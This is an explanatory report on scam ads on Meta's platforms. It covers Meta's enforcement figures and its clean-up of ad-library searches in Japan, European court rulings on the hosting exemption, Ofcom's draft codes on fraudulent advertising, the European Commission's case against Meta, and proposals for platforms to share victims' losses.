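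Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That leaves nearly 13 million that someone had reported first. GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026) points out that the 92% covers only ads that Meta removed, and that an ad may have reached many users before its removal even if none of them reported it.

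The company also cites a fall in user reports, but it has published several versions of the figure:

| Fall in reports | What Meta counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Reports of celeb-bait ads, relative to all ad views worldwide | First half of 2025 | Meta |
| 58% | Reports of scam ads worldwide | 18 months to late 2025 | Horwitz and Tham |
| 50% | Reports of scams | Year to December 2025 | Carrier Management |
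| More than 80% | Reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities | Not stated; published August 2026 | Meta |

These numbers may all be correct, but they do not measure the same thing. The 22% is a fall in reports relative to ad views, so it would appear even if users sent the same number of reports while ad views grew by 28%. The 80% covers the people whom Meta's system protects best, and scammers have been switching to impersonating other people.

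User reports are also a poor guide to how much fraud remains. Meta itself warns that platforms cannot rely on them alone, because many people do not recognise a scam or never learn that they were cheated. The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to complain. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram in the EU took 11 to 20 clicks, according to GeekRadar. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to cut this to two clicks binding. The company has four months to comply, after which reports may rise even if scams do not.

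A better measure would be prevalence, the share of all views that go to prohibited content. Meta already publishes it for other problems. The key findings of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 put nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, but include no prevalence figure for scam ads.

Outside evidence suggests that many scam ads get past Meta's systems. In 2025, Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages reported by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre and one of the EU's trusted flaggers. Debunk.org estimates that these pages had run about 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026).

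### Outside review and voluntary charters

Meta funds the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of its content decisions. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board gave its first decision on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement in the second half of 2025. In September 2026 it criticised Meta's protection against deepfakes in two more decisions, mainly about the harassment of refugees and women, not fraud (MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026)).

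Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a particular post, but its recommendations are not binding. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure does not show how many it has carried out. The Board also works case by case, after the content has appeared, and cannot compensate Peter.

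Some governments have sought agreements with the companies before legislating. In November 2023 a dozen online services, including Facebook, Google, TikTok and X, signed the UK's Online Fraud Charter, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to verify new advertisers. The British government published a wider fraud strategy in March 2026. It would shift more responsibility to technology, telecoms and financial firms, but critics told The Record that it did not impose substantial obligations on them.

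Hong Kong's voluntary "anti-scam charter" shows how little such an agreement can require. According to documents Reuters obtained, Meta's staff helped financial regulators draft it in 2025 and coordinated with Google to present a "united front". A Meta lobbyist wrote that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. The lobbyist added that the final text "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development". Google said it had joined voluntarily. The regulators replied that verification was one of many possible protections and that those involved in the charter had no power to impose it.

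### The ad library searches in Japan

The main objection to relying on company rules is that the companies also choose how to measure success. Meta's conduct in Japan in 2024 is the best-documented example. Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser, and its staff noticed that the regulators were checking its progress by searching its ad library, a public database of the ads it runs.

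Meta removed scam ads more aggressively, but it also targeted the searches used to check for them. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted suspicious results from both Meta's ad library and its platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to improve the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

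Within a few months the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent ruling-party legislator, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared, but the documents do not prove that the cleaner searches were the reason.

Meta then made the method part of a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid those that Meta had already blocked, and made the system recheck any ad that a new search turned up.

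The playbook also advised staff to offer a voluntary verification scheme a year before an expected law and to ask for time to let it work. Six months later, Meta would require checks only for "new and risky" advertisers.

Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the search clean-up "regulatory theater". Stone replied that it was not misleading. He argued that Meta deletes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so cleaner searches mean fewer scam ads are running. He also denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

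Stone is right that each deletion protects the users who would have seen that ad, but deleting the ads that regulators look for changes regulators' search results far more than it changes what users see. If 10,000 scam ads are running and a regulator's usual searches find 200 of them, deleting those 200 cuts the regulator's count to zero but the real total by only 2%. A regulator could avoid this by drawing a random sample from all the ads shown to users, because Meta could not know in advance which ones to remove.

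## The view that a platform which ranks ads answers for them

Before the fake video of Anna Reid reaches Peter, Meta reviews it, predicts that he will respond, ranks it above a real bank's ad and charges the fraudster for showing it. Supporters of this view argue that a company which does all this takes part in the advertising and so should not get the EU's hosting exemption.

The ad auction strengthens the argument for holding platforms liable. The fraudster wrote the lie, but the platform's system predicted which users were most likely to act on it and let the ad win over a higher bid.

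In *Google France* (2010), a case about ads beside search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it charges for ads and sets the terms. It told national courts to consider factors such as the company's role in writing the ad. Claimants therefore have to show that the platform does more than sell ad space.

### Three separate grounds

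Reports on the recent European cases often run together three legal grounds.

| Ground | What Reid would argue | What Meta could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Active role | Meta controls who sees the ad, so it is not a neutral host, whatever it knew | Its software treats every ad alike |
| Knowledge from review | Meta checked the ad before showing it, so it knew what the ad contained | Software did the checking, and no employee saw the ad |
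| Personal data | Reid's face and name are personal data, and Meta had no lawful basis for publishing them | The advertiser alone decided to use them |

A platform can lose the hosting exemption if it plays an active role or knows about the illegal content. Losing the exemption does not in itself make the platform liable, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. Reid would still have to prove a claim under national law, for example for misuse of her image. The exemption does not block a claim based on data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, puts duties directly on any company that helps decide why and how to use someone's personal data.

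### The duty to look for copies

The earliest of the four main judgments relied on none of these grounds. Fraudsters had copied the face and voice of Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, to advertise weight-loss products. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt, an appeal court, ruled that after a specific report Meta had to delete the reported ads and also search for fakes with the same meaning (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*).

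The same court had already applied this rule to a false quotation that Facebook users attributed to the politician Renate Künast, according to Digital Watch's *German court orders Meta to delete defamatory content*. The court treated Meta as a host that had received notice, so the exemption remained, but each notice now covered more. Hirschhausen's lawyer, speaking for the winning side, said that people in his position could now sue directly and claim damages if similar fakes stayed up (heise's *Doctor wins in court*). The court ruled in interim proceedings, in which German law allows no further appeal, and awarded no damages.

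### Ads as personal data

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site saying that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed the ad within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The woman was still exposed even though Russmedia had done what notice and takedown requires.

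The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the ad (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Before publishing an ad with sensitive data, an operator in this position must check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse the ad unless it establishes that the person has given explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies. PwC's *Responsibility of online marketplace operator for processing data contained in advertisements* explains that the operator cannot rely on the hosting exemption to escape these duties.

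Reid's difficulty is that the GDPR treats data as sensitive only if it concerns matters such as health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A video in which she recommends a trading scheme reveals nothing of the kind, though one that invented an illness for her might. She could still argue that Meta is a controller of her ordinary data, but the court spelled out the duty to check consent before publication only for sensitive data.

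Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Lawyers writing on LexBlog caution that it depended on a severe breach of privacy and on particular facts. According to a commentary on Mondaq, it could affect any advertising business that distributes, amplifies or earns money from users' content, especially if the business also profiles its audience. The Court of Justice's interpretation is final and binds courts throughout the EU, but the Romanian court that asked for it has to decide the woman's case.

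### The Warsaw ruling on Meta's role

Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the Polish parcel company InPost, and his wife, the television presenter Omenaa Mensah, sued Meta in 2024 over fraudulent investment ads. One used a deepfake of Brzoska explaining how he made money. Another falsely claimed that someone had assaulted Mensah. A Warsaw court banned such ads until the case ends, and Meta appealed.

The Warsaw Court of Appeal ruled on 27 March 2026 that Meta could not rely on the hosting exemption for ads and sponsored posts. XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model* quotes the written reasons. The judges observed that Meta decides whether to accept an ad, takes payment for it and supplies tools that extend the ad's reach and find its audience. Meta also has access to the content before publication, when it accepts the order. The judges called Meta's role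 "conscious, active and directed at generating financial gain".

This reasoning relies on both Meta's active role and the knowledge it gained from reviewing the ads. The judges also inferred knowledge more traditionally, from the couple's reports. Meta had removed only some of the ads they reported, so it plausibly knew that equivalent ones remained. Judge Seeborg in California had treated Meta's targeting tools as neutral in *Suddeth* three days earlier, so the two courts drew opposite conclusions from similar facts about the company.

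The court kept the ban on the ads about Mensah because it applied to clearly defined content. It set aside the ban protecting Brzoska as too broad, since Meta might have had to monitor whole categories of content, including ordinary posts by businesses. The judges doubted Meta's claim that it lacked the technology to do more, given that it uses AI to run its platforms, but they thought general preventive duties should not be imposed in interim proceedings.

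The ruling is not a final judgment on liability. The couple only had to show that their claim was plausible, and the main case, including any damages, continues. XYZ.pl discloses that the couple's investment fund owns a stake in the outlet, but the law firm REVERA's *Poland Seeks a €250 Million Fine Against Meta from the European Commission* gives the same account of the decision. Brzoska's lawyer planned a narrower application. Radio Kraków's *Rafał Brzoska kontra Meta* reports that in August 2026 Brzoska complained publicly that his children were sending him screenshots of the fakes.

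### A navigation app and the meaning of control

The next step came from a case about a navigation app rather than advertising. Coyote System, whose French app passes on drivers' warnings about roadside checks, challenged a French ban on relaying some of them. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice held that a host must have neither knowledge of nor control over the information it stores. A company has control if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority users' information is sent out (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Information society services*, 2026).

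Matheson stresses that knowledge and control are independent, so a company with control can lose the exemption even if it knew nothing. The court still considers sorting, indexing and basic recommendation compatible with neutrality, having accepted basic recommendation in an earlier case about YouTube. A company loses the exemption when its algorithm goes further and determines distribution in the company's own interest.

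The court then considered knowledge in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google over YouTube videos by five creators that promoted gambling. Before sharing advertising revenue with the creators, Google had examined each channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. This review gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, so it lost the exemption. A claimant could argue that Meta learns at least as much from checking an ad's video, text and targeting. Meta would probably answer that mainly automated review does not give it knowledge. Goldman criticised Seeborg's ruling in *Bouck* on the same point.

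### The Finanzfluss judgment

Thomas Kehl co-founded Finanzfluss, a German financial education brand. From 2024, unknown people used its logo and Kehl's name and picture to recommend investments on Facebook and Instagram, and several people who lost money contacted the company. Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone. Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of them, according to The Express Tribune's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026), and near-identical ads kept appearing. Many news reports called the ads deepfakes, but Wannenmacher notes that the court's summary mentions only the logo, name and picture. The court's reasoning does not depend on whether the fraudsters used AI.

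On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against Meta in case 2-06 O 234/25. Meta had argued that it was a neutral host and that users were responsible for content, targeting and placement. The judges replied, relying on the Coyote ruling, that Meta's auction decides which ad appears, when and where, and that its algorithms decide what users see in their feeds. They contrasted this with Mastodon and Bluesky, which in their basic form show posts chronologically. Because the judgment relies on Meta's active role, the judges did not need to find that Meta had read the ads.

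Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, sets out the orders:

- Meta must stop distributing the fakes, including versions that alter the name slightly, such as "finanzfluss499". Each future violation can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros.
- It must list the web address of every fake, how many views each received and how much Meta earned from it. The court set no time limit on how far back this goes.
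- It must compensate Finanzfluss and Kehl for their losses, and Kehl also for non-financial harm. The court has not yet fixed an amount.
- It must pay 3,568.81 euros in legal fees from before the lawsuit, plus interest.

The disclosure order may matter most to people outside the case, who rarely learn what a platform earned from a particular fake ad. The ban covers only specific examples and near-identical variations, and the court rejected broader wording as too vague. The judgment is not final. Meta said in September that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

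### The objection that the rule punishes ranking itself

On 6 October 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the fullest criticism of the Finanzfluss judgment. In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) accepts that algorithms give online services some control over how content reaches users. But ranking runs automatically, and no employee reads each item first. Johnson argues that treating ranking as proof of knowledge would require platforms to know about all the illegal content on their services. The EU's exemption depends on knowledge because no platform can do this.

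Johnson also expects the rule to do harm without stopping fraud. It punishes the platform, so it gives the fraudster no more reason to stop. Search engines, news feeds and streaming services all rank content, and a company that fears liability may rank less. Users would then see random, irrelevant ads. Small businesses and charities would suffer most, since targeting lets them spend a small budget on people likely to be interested, and free services would lose the revenue that pays for them. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* adds the common concern that platforms will remove too much content.

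The legal part of the objection does not apply to the Frankfurt ruling, which relied on control and did not treat ranking as evidence of knowledge. The Court of Justice regards control as a separate reason to deny the exemption. Johnson's practical point still holds, because a platform could lose its protection over an ad that no reasonable check would have caught.

National law can soften that result. In Germany, a claimant can generally get an order to stop without proving fault, but must prove fault to win damages. A platform with good checks could therefore avoid paying damages for an ad its checks missed. It would still have to defend itself in court, and the cost of doing so is one of EFF's main worries about weakening Section 230.

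Meta may not be able to deter fraudsters, but it can refuse their ads. Under the Finanzfluss order, Meta does not have to show ads at random. It could keep targeting them and give extra scrutiny to those that show a well-known person recommending an investment.

The objection is much stronger for ordinary posts. The Finanzfluss court relied on the ranking of feeds as well as the ad auction, and almost every large platform ranks its feed in its own interest, to keep users watching. On that reasoning, little would seem to remain of the "basic recommendation" that the Court of Justice says it still protects. The Warsaw court's reasoning avoids much of this problem because it covers only ads and sponsored posts, which Meta accepts for a fee after a review.

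But if checking an ad gives a platform knowledge, a platform that checks nothing is safer. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, which is in force, is meant to prevent this. Under it, good-faith voluntary searches for illegal content do not by themselves forfeit the exemption. The Warsaw court held that Meta could not rely on Article 7 either. That may be justified because Meta's review is part of accepting a paid order, but a platform could still conclude that a lighter review is safer.

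### What the EU's highest court would settle

The Court of Justice has defined control only under the 2000 directive on electronic commerce. The Digital Services Act replaced the directive's hosting rule but kept its content and the language about neutrality, so the court will probably interpret the two rules the same way, though Matheson regards the point as open. If Meta appeals in the Finanzfluss case, the appeal court could ask the Court of Justice to decide the point. The European Commission's separate case against Meta is about how the company manages risk, so it would not settle the question.

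A ruling could decide whether an ad auction amounts to control, and whether a ranked feed does. It could also settle how *Google France* fits with the Coyote ruling, whether automated review counts as knowledge and how much Article 7 protects. If the court held that an auction is control, platforms throughout the EU would lose the exemption for the ads they rank. On Matheson's reading of the Coyote ruling, they could also no longer use the ban on general monitoring as a defence, so national laws could require them to screen ads in advance.

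Even that would leave national courts to decide whether a platform was at fault and what it owes. It would also help Reid more than Peter. The claimants in all four judgments were people whose identities someone had misused, and none of the courts ordered a platform to repay a person who had lost money to the fraud. Peter would have to find his own claim in national law and prove that the platform's conduct, and not only the fraudster's, caused his loss.

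## The view that regulators should supervise platforms' systems

Court orders protect one claimant at a time. The Finanzfluss judgment covers a single brand and its co-founder, and the Warsaw court lifted the ban protecting Rafał Brzoska, which it found too broad. Supporters of supervision want a regulator to impose the general duties that these courts would not. Under their approach, the law requires platforms to run good systems against fraudulent ads, and a public authority inspects those systems and fines companies that fall short. The EU has such a law in force. The UK has passed one but is still writing the detailed rules.

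### Why inspect systems instead of ads

The hypothetical platform whose software misses 500 scams a day would miss more than 180,000 a year, too many for courts to examine one by one. A regulator can ask why the software misses them, whether the same few advertisers placed them and how long they stayed up. One improvement can then protect thousands of people who would never have sued.

Supervision also puts less pressure on platforms to block honest ads. A platform that pays for every scam it misses will tighten its filter. If regulators judge its systems as a whole, it can miss some scams without breaking the law. Ofcom accepts in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026) that some platforms may still remove lawful ads to be safe, but expects their interest in advertising revenue to limit this.

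A regulator can also obtain information that victims cannot. Before drafting its rules, Ofcom formally demanded details of platforms' advertising systems. Ben Fogle's lawyers could not find the ads that used his face.

Banks already work under rules of this kind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, requires them to check who their customers are and what risks those customers pose. Platforms have less reason to make such checks unless required to. After consulting on online advertising, the UK government said the industry had done too little about illegal ads because of misaligned incentives and a lack of transparency.

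### The duties in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but platforms do not yet have to comply with its duties on fraudulent ads. Section 38 requires social networks and similar services to have "proportionate" systems against such ads, and section 39 requires the same of search engines. According to Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026), what is proportionate depends particularly on how much harm a type of ad could do and how far the platform controls where ads appear.

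Only the largest services have these duties. A social network falls into Category 1 if it recommends content and has 34 million UK users, or if it has 7 million and also lets users forward or share content. Category 2A covers search services with more than 7 million UK users. Ofcom (2026) gave Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as examples of Category 1 services when it announced the draft rules.

The offences that can make an ad fraudulent, listed in section 40, include promoting an investment without the approval of an FCA-authorised firm, unless an exemption applies. This makes the fake video of Anna Reid easier to deal with, because the platform only has to establish that the ad promotes an investment and that nobody with the legal right to promote it made or approved the ad. It does not have to prove that the video is fake or that the trading scheme does not exist.

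The UK government's *Major law changes to protect people from scam adverts online* explains that Ofcom, the regulator, will judge whether a company's measures are adequate. Ofcom will not rule on individual ads. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and can also have services blocked in the UK.

### What advertisers would have to prove

Ofcom's draft codes of 10 July 2026 contain nearly 40 measures, with matching versions for social networks and search engines. The measures are recommendations, but the law treats a platform that follows them as complying with its duties (a "safe harbour"). A platform can take other steps if it can show that they also meet the duties.

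Each platform would begin by identifying the signs of fraud on its own service. The examples in Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Summary of each section* (2026) include impersonation of public figures, deepfakes, cloaked pages, unusual web addresses and suspicious account behaviour. Legitimate ads can share some of these features, so the platform would also look for combinations of them. It would repeat this assessment at least once a year and use it to decide which ads and accounts need closer attention.

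Advertisers would then face four checks, all of which should take place before UK users see the ads. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) describes the checks in detail.

| What the platform checks | Who faces the check | Examples of evidence | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the account holder works for the person or organisation advertised | All new accounts | A passcode sent to the organisation's email domain, a company payment card, control of its website | No ads to UK users |
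| Whether the platform has banned the account holder before | All new accounts | Payment details, phone number and email address, compared with those of banned accounts | No account, or restrictions if the platform only suspects a match |
| Whether the account shows signs of fraud | All new accounts | Very fast account creation, stolen payment details, a "British" company run from abroad that is not on the UK register | Limits on spending, audience, targeting or ad format, or review of each ad before it runs |
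| Whether the law allows the advertiser to promote financial products | Anyone advertising them, on new or existing accounts | The FCA's register of authorised firms and its list of suspect ones | No financial ads |

Ofcom does not require a passport or driving licence for any of them. It lets platforms choose the evidence because methods of proving identity are changing, with digital driving licences and a voluntary digital ID on the way. The stricter SCAM Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require platforms to verify every advertiser's government identification.

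Suppose Reid's impersonator opens an account for an invented company called Harbour Wealth. The platform checks that the account holder works for Harbour Wealth, but not that Reid agreed to appear in its video. The fraudster controls the company's website and email address, so they may well pass the check. Ofcom expects this check to work best against accounts that pose as someone else, and less well against impersonation inside the ad.

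The check on financial permission is a bigger obstacle because Harbour Wealth is not on the FCA's register. If the fraudster instead claims to represent a real firm on the register, the platform sends a code to an email address at that firm's registered domain, and the fraudster never sees it. Ofcom says the evidence suggests that this check would significantly reduce fraudulent financial ads.

But the platform first has to recognise the video as a financial ad, and the fraudster will not declare it as one. Ofcom concludes that platforms will need software to scan every ad before it runs, because they carry millions of ads a year. Such scanning is the check most likely to stop the fake video, but the July draft contains no measure on it. Ofcom planned to consult on such a measure separately in autumn 2026.

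Other gaps could help a determined fraudster. An advertising agency would have to prove its link to only one of its clients, so an agency with one real client could falsely claim to represent others, though the platform would be expected to check again if the agency suddenly began advertising a much better-known brand. Platforms could also phase in the general checks on existing accounts, starting with the riskiest.

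Ofcom expects that tougher checks will lead more fraudsters to hijack genuine accounts. Platforms would therefore need a security mechanism on every advertising account and an easy way for owners to report a takeover. They would also repeat checks when, for example, a dormant account becomes active, changes its name or starts advertising financial products.

### Intermediaries, AI tools, removal and bans

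A platform that sells ad space through intermediaries may be unable to carry out these checks itself. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) proposes that such a platform use "all reasonable endeavours" to get as close as possible to the same result. The platform could require the intermediaries to verify advertisers, or reject a winning bid that does not meet its conditions. It would not have to do anything commercially unreasonable, but Ofcom warns that a step can be reasonable even if it reduces revenue.

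Platforms that give advertisers generative AI tools would have to test whether fraudsters could misuse them. They would test before launch, as soon as practicable afterwards and then at regular intervals. One method is "red teaming", in which testers try to make the tool produce scams and record which tricks work. A platform whose tool generates well-known public figures could then filter requests and results. Testing might have caught the weakness that a Reuters reporter found in Meta's Advantage+ Creative. However, platforms would choose their own tests, and Ofcom sets no pass mark. The measure also would not help if the fraudster made Reid's video with another company's software.

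For ads that get through, each platform would set its own performance targets for moderation and provide enough staff and training to meet them. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) contains no deadline for removing a fraudulent ad. Ofcom expects platforms to act as quickly as is feasible for the service and the ad, a standard no more precise than the EU's "expeditiously".

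Peter would find it easier to complain. Platforms would have to treat his complaint as a reason to suspect the ad and review it, unless it was manifestly unfounded. Law enforcement and other expert bodies would have a dedicated reporting channel. Advertisers could appeal, and if they won, the platform would have to try to stop its software from taking down the same ad again.

Platforms would also have to ban advertisers who post fraudulent ads and take reasonable steps to keep them out. The ban would cover only paid ads that people in the UK can see. A banned fraudster could still advertise in Ireland and publish ordinary posts in the UK, although Ofcom's separate codes on illegal content apply to those posts. Ofcom explains that the Act is designed to protect UK users and that its advertising duties do not cover users' own content.

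Finally, each platform would keep an ad library that anyone could search by keyword, phrase or account name. It would include every ad that UK users could see, for a year after the ad last ran. This could make it harder to repeat Meta's clean-up in Japan, because under the draft's wording an ad would stay on record after the platform took it down.

### Costs, benefits and responses

Ofcom estimates that the measures it could price would cost each service £15 million to £45 million over ten years. Checking advertisers is among the cheaper parts. Sending a passcode costs about 4p by email and 5p by text, so a platform with 400,000 new advertising accounts a year would pay £16,000 to £20,000 for the codes. Staff, software and the more complicated checks would cost more.

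The benefits are less certain. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annex 8* (2026) starts from an estimate that fraudulent ads cost the UK £726 million to £809 million a year, including wider costs to the economy. Ofcom assumes the codes would cut this cost by 10% to 30%, a benefit of £70 million to £240 million a year, or £600 million to £2 billion over ten years. No trial supports the 10% to 30% range, which Ofcom uses only to illustrate a "modest" reduction.

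Even so, a small reduction in harm would offset the cost of the codes. If they covered ten services and each paid the highest estimated cost, the total would be £450 million. Using Ofcom's lower estimate of harm, a reduction of about 7.5% would cover that. The total excludes measures whose cost Ofcom could not estimate. It also excludes the revenue platforms would lose on fraudulent ads, which Ofcom considers irrelevant.

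Ofcom's decisions are due by mid-2027, and Parliament must then approve the codes. Consumer and law enforcement bodies had already called for checks on advertisers. In response to a 2024 call for evidence, Which? argued that the customer checks used in finance would be a useful addition to online services. The National Economic Crime Centre, which coordinates the UK's response to economic crime, wanted closer checks on some advertisers than on others.

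Businesses can be victims of impersonation, but as advertisers they would also face the checks. UKFT, a British fashion and textile trade body, asked its members how fraudulent ads affected them and whether the measures would be effective and proportionate. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Ofcom's Request for Research on Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* states that the institute's research directly informed the proposals. Ofcom cites the institute's finding that current checks are patchy because platforms often design ad buying to be as easy as possible.

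### The EU's risk duties

Since 2023, Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to consumers, and companies must consider how their advertising systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires companies to reduce these risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It lists examples, such as changing an advertising system or marking deepfakes prominently, but leaves much of the choice to the company.

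Two other articles in force make ads more transparent. Article 26 requires platforms to tell users that something is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep a public ad library with details of the advertiser, the targeting and the number of people reached. But if a platform removes an ad as illegal or against its rules, the library must omit the ad's content and the advertiser's name and give the reasons for removal. Researchers therefore lose much of the information they need to study fraudulent ads.

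Neither article expressly requires platforms to verify the names advertisers give. The Payment Services Regulation, which is close to final adoption, would add a check on financial advertisers.

### The Commission's case against Meta

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had breached the risk duties on Facebook and Instagram. It had opened the proceedings in April 2024.

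The first part of the finding is about Meta's risk assessments. According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the harm from scam ads was, and did not sufficiently examine tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including AI-generated or altered content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The fake video of Reid closely resembles this kind of content.

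The Commission also found that Meta had not put in place or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers, often automatically. It found that users who spotted such ads lacked adequate tools to report them.

The European Commission suggested several remedies besides exchanging warning signals with banks. Meta could identify who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers, and make it easy for users to report suspected scams in bulk. It could also train and equip its human reviewers better and use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics. Meta could instead propose other measures that work equally well.

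Meta rejects the finding. It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to the act's 6% limit, depending on how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was repeated. Meta could also offer binding commitments, as it did over its reporting tools in November.

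A final decision could help victims in the EU too. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act, which is in force, lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the act, and national courts may not contradict a Commission decision. A victim in Peter's position would still have to prove that the breach caused the loss.

### Slow cases, loose standards and companies' own data

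The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings against Meta. In its case against X, the first to end in a fine under the Digital Services Act, it took 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision in December 2025. At the same pace, the Meta case would end in May 2028. In the UK, Ofcom's final codes will come nearly four years after the Online Safety Act. Ofcom says platforms "do not need to wait", but it cannot fine them for inaction until the duties take effect. Litigation can be just as slow, and Andrew Forrest's case against Meta is still running two and a half years after a judge refused to dismiss it.

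Companies and regulators can also disagree about what standards such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" require. Ofcom keeps its measures flexible so that platforms can adapt them as fraudsters change tactics. The codes set out procedures but contain no target for reducing fraud, so a platform could follow every measure, keep the safe harbour and still show as many scam ads as before. The Commission has more freedom to look at results, and it relied partly on the fact that the risk on Meta's services had remained largely unchanged. But companies get less warning of what the EU rules require.

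Both systems also rely on information that the platforms collect about themselves. For its draft, Ofcom gathered platforms' estimates of the share of ad views that go to fraudulent ads. The estimates ranged from close to zero to about 2%. At 2%, a person who sees 50 ads a day would see one scam ad a day. Ofcom removed each company's figure from the published table, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimates differ because some platforms have more fraud or because the companies count it differently.

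Ofcom's proposals include an internal team at each platform to check that its measures work, records that the regulator can examine, and a public ad library. The library would normally show how many people an advertiser aimed to reach, not how many saw the ad, so researchers could not use it to calculate the share of views that go to scams. In the EU, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission also used outside evidence against Meta, including published material and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

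## The view that platforms should share victims' losses

Fines under the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act go to public funds, not to victims like Peter, the retired driver who sent his savings to a fraudster. Supporters of loss-sharing want the platform that showed him the ad to bear part of his loss. Australia has passed a law that allows this, but its main duties do not start until 31 March 2027. The EU's Payment Services Regulation would let banks recover from platforms some of the money they refund to customers. Its final vote is due on 14 December 2026.

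### Why the cheapest preventer should pay

The argument comes from the economics of accidents. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

Suppose a fake ad would lead 20 people to lose €5,000 each, or €100,000 in total. Platform staff could find the ad by checking 1,000 suspicious financial ads at €5 each, which costs €5,000. The victims' banks could find the 20 transfers only by phoning the customers behind 40,000 similar payments at €3 each, which costs €120,000. The platform can therefore prevent the losses at a lower cost, but if it bears none of them, checking costs it €5,000 plus the lost ad fee and saves it nothing. If it bears 10% of the losses, checking saves it €10,000 and is worthwhile unless the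 fraudster would have paid more than €5,000 for the ad.

These numbers are invented, and in some cases the bank could prevent the loss more cheaply than the platform. A bank that has received complaints about an account can block later transfers to it at almost no cost. Customers can prevent some losses too. The agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rejects a requirement to refund every scam, partly because customers might become less careful.

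Banks have reason to support loss-sharing because they would pay less. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) describes their complaint that people often expect banks to compensate victims even when the fraud began outside the banks' control.

Under the simplest version of this view, a platform would pay for every loss, however careful it had been. This would give it the strongest reason to stop scams, but also to turn away honest advertisers. In Australia and the EU, a platform pays only if it failed to do something the law required.

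### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 puts duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms because a single scam often passes through all three. According to the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026), the framework's six principles require companies to adopt policies against scams, to prevent, detect and disrupt them, to report information about them to the competition regulator, and to respond to the people affected.

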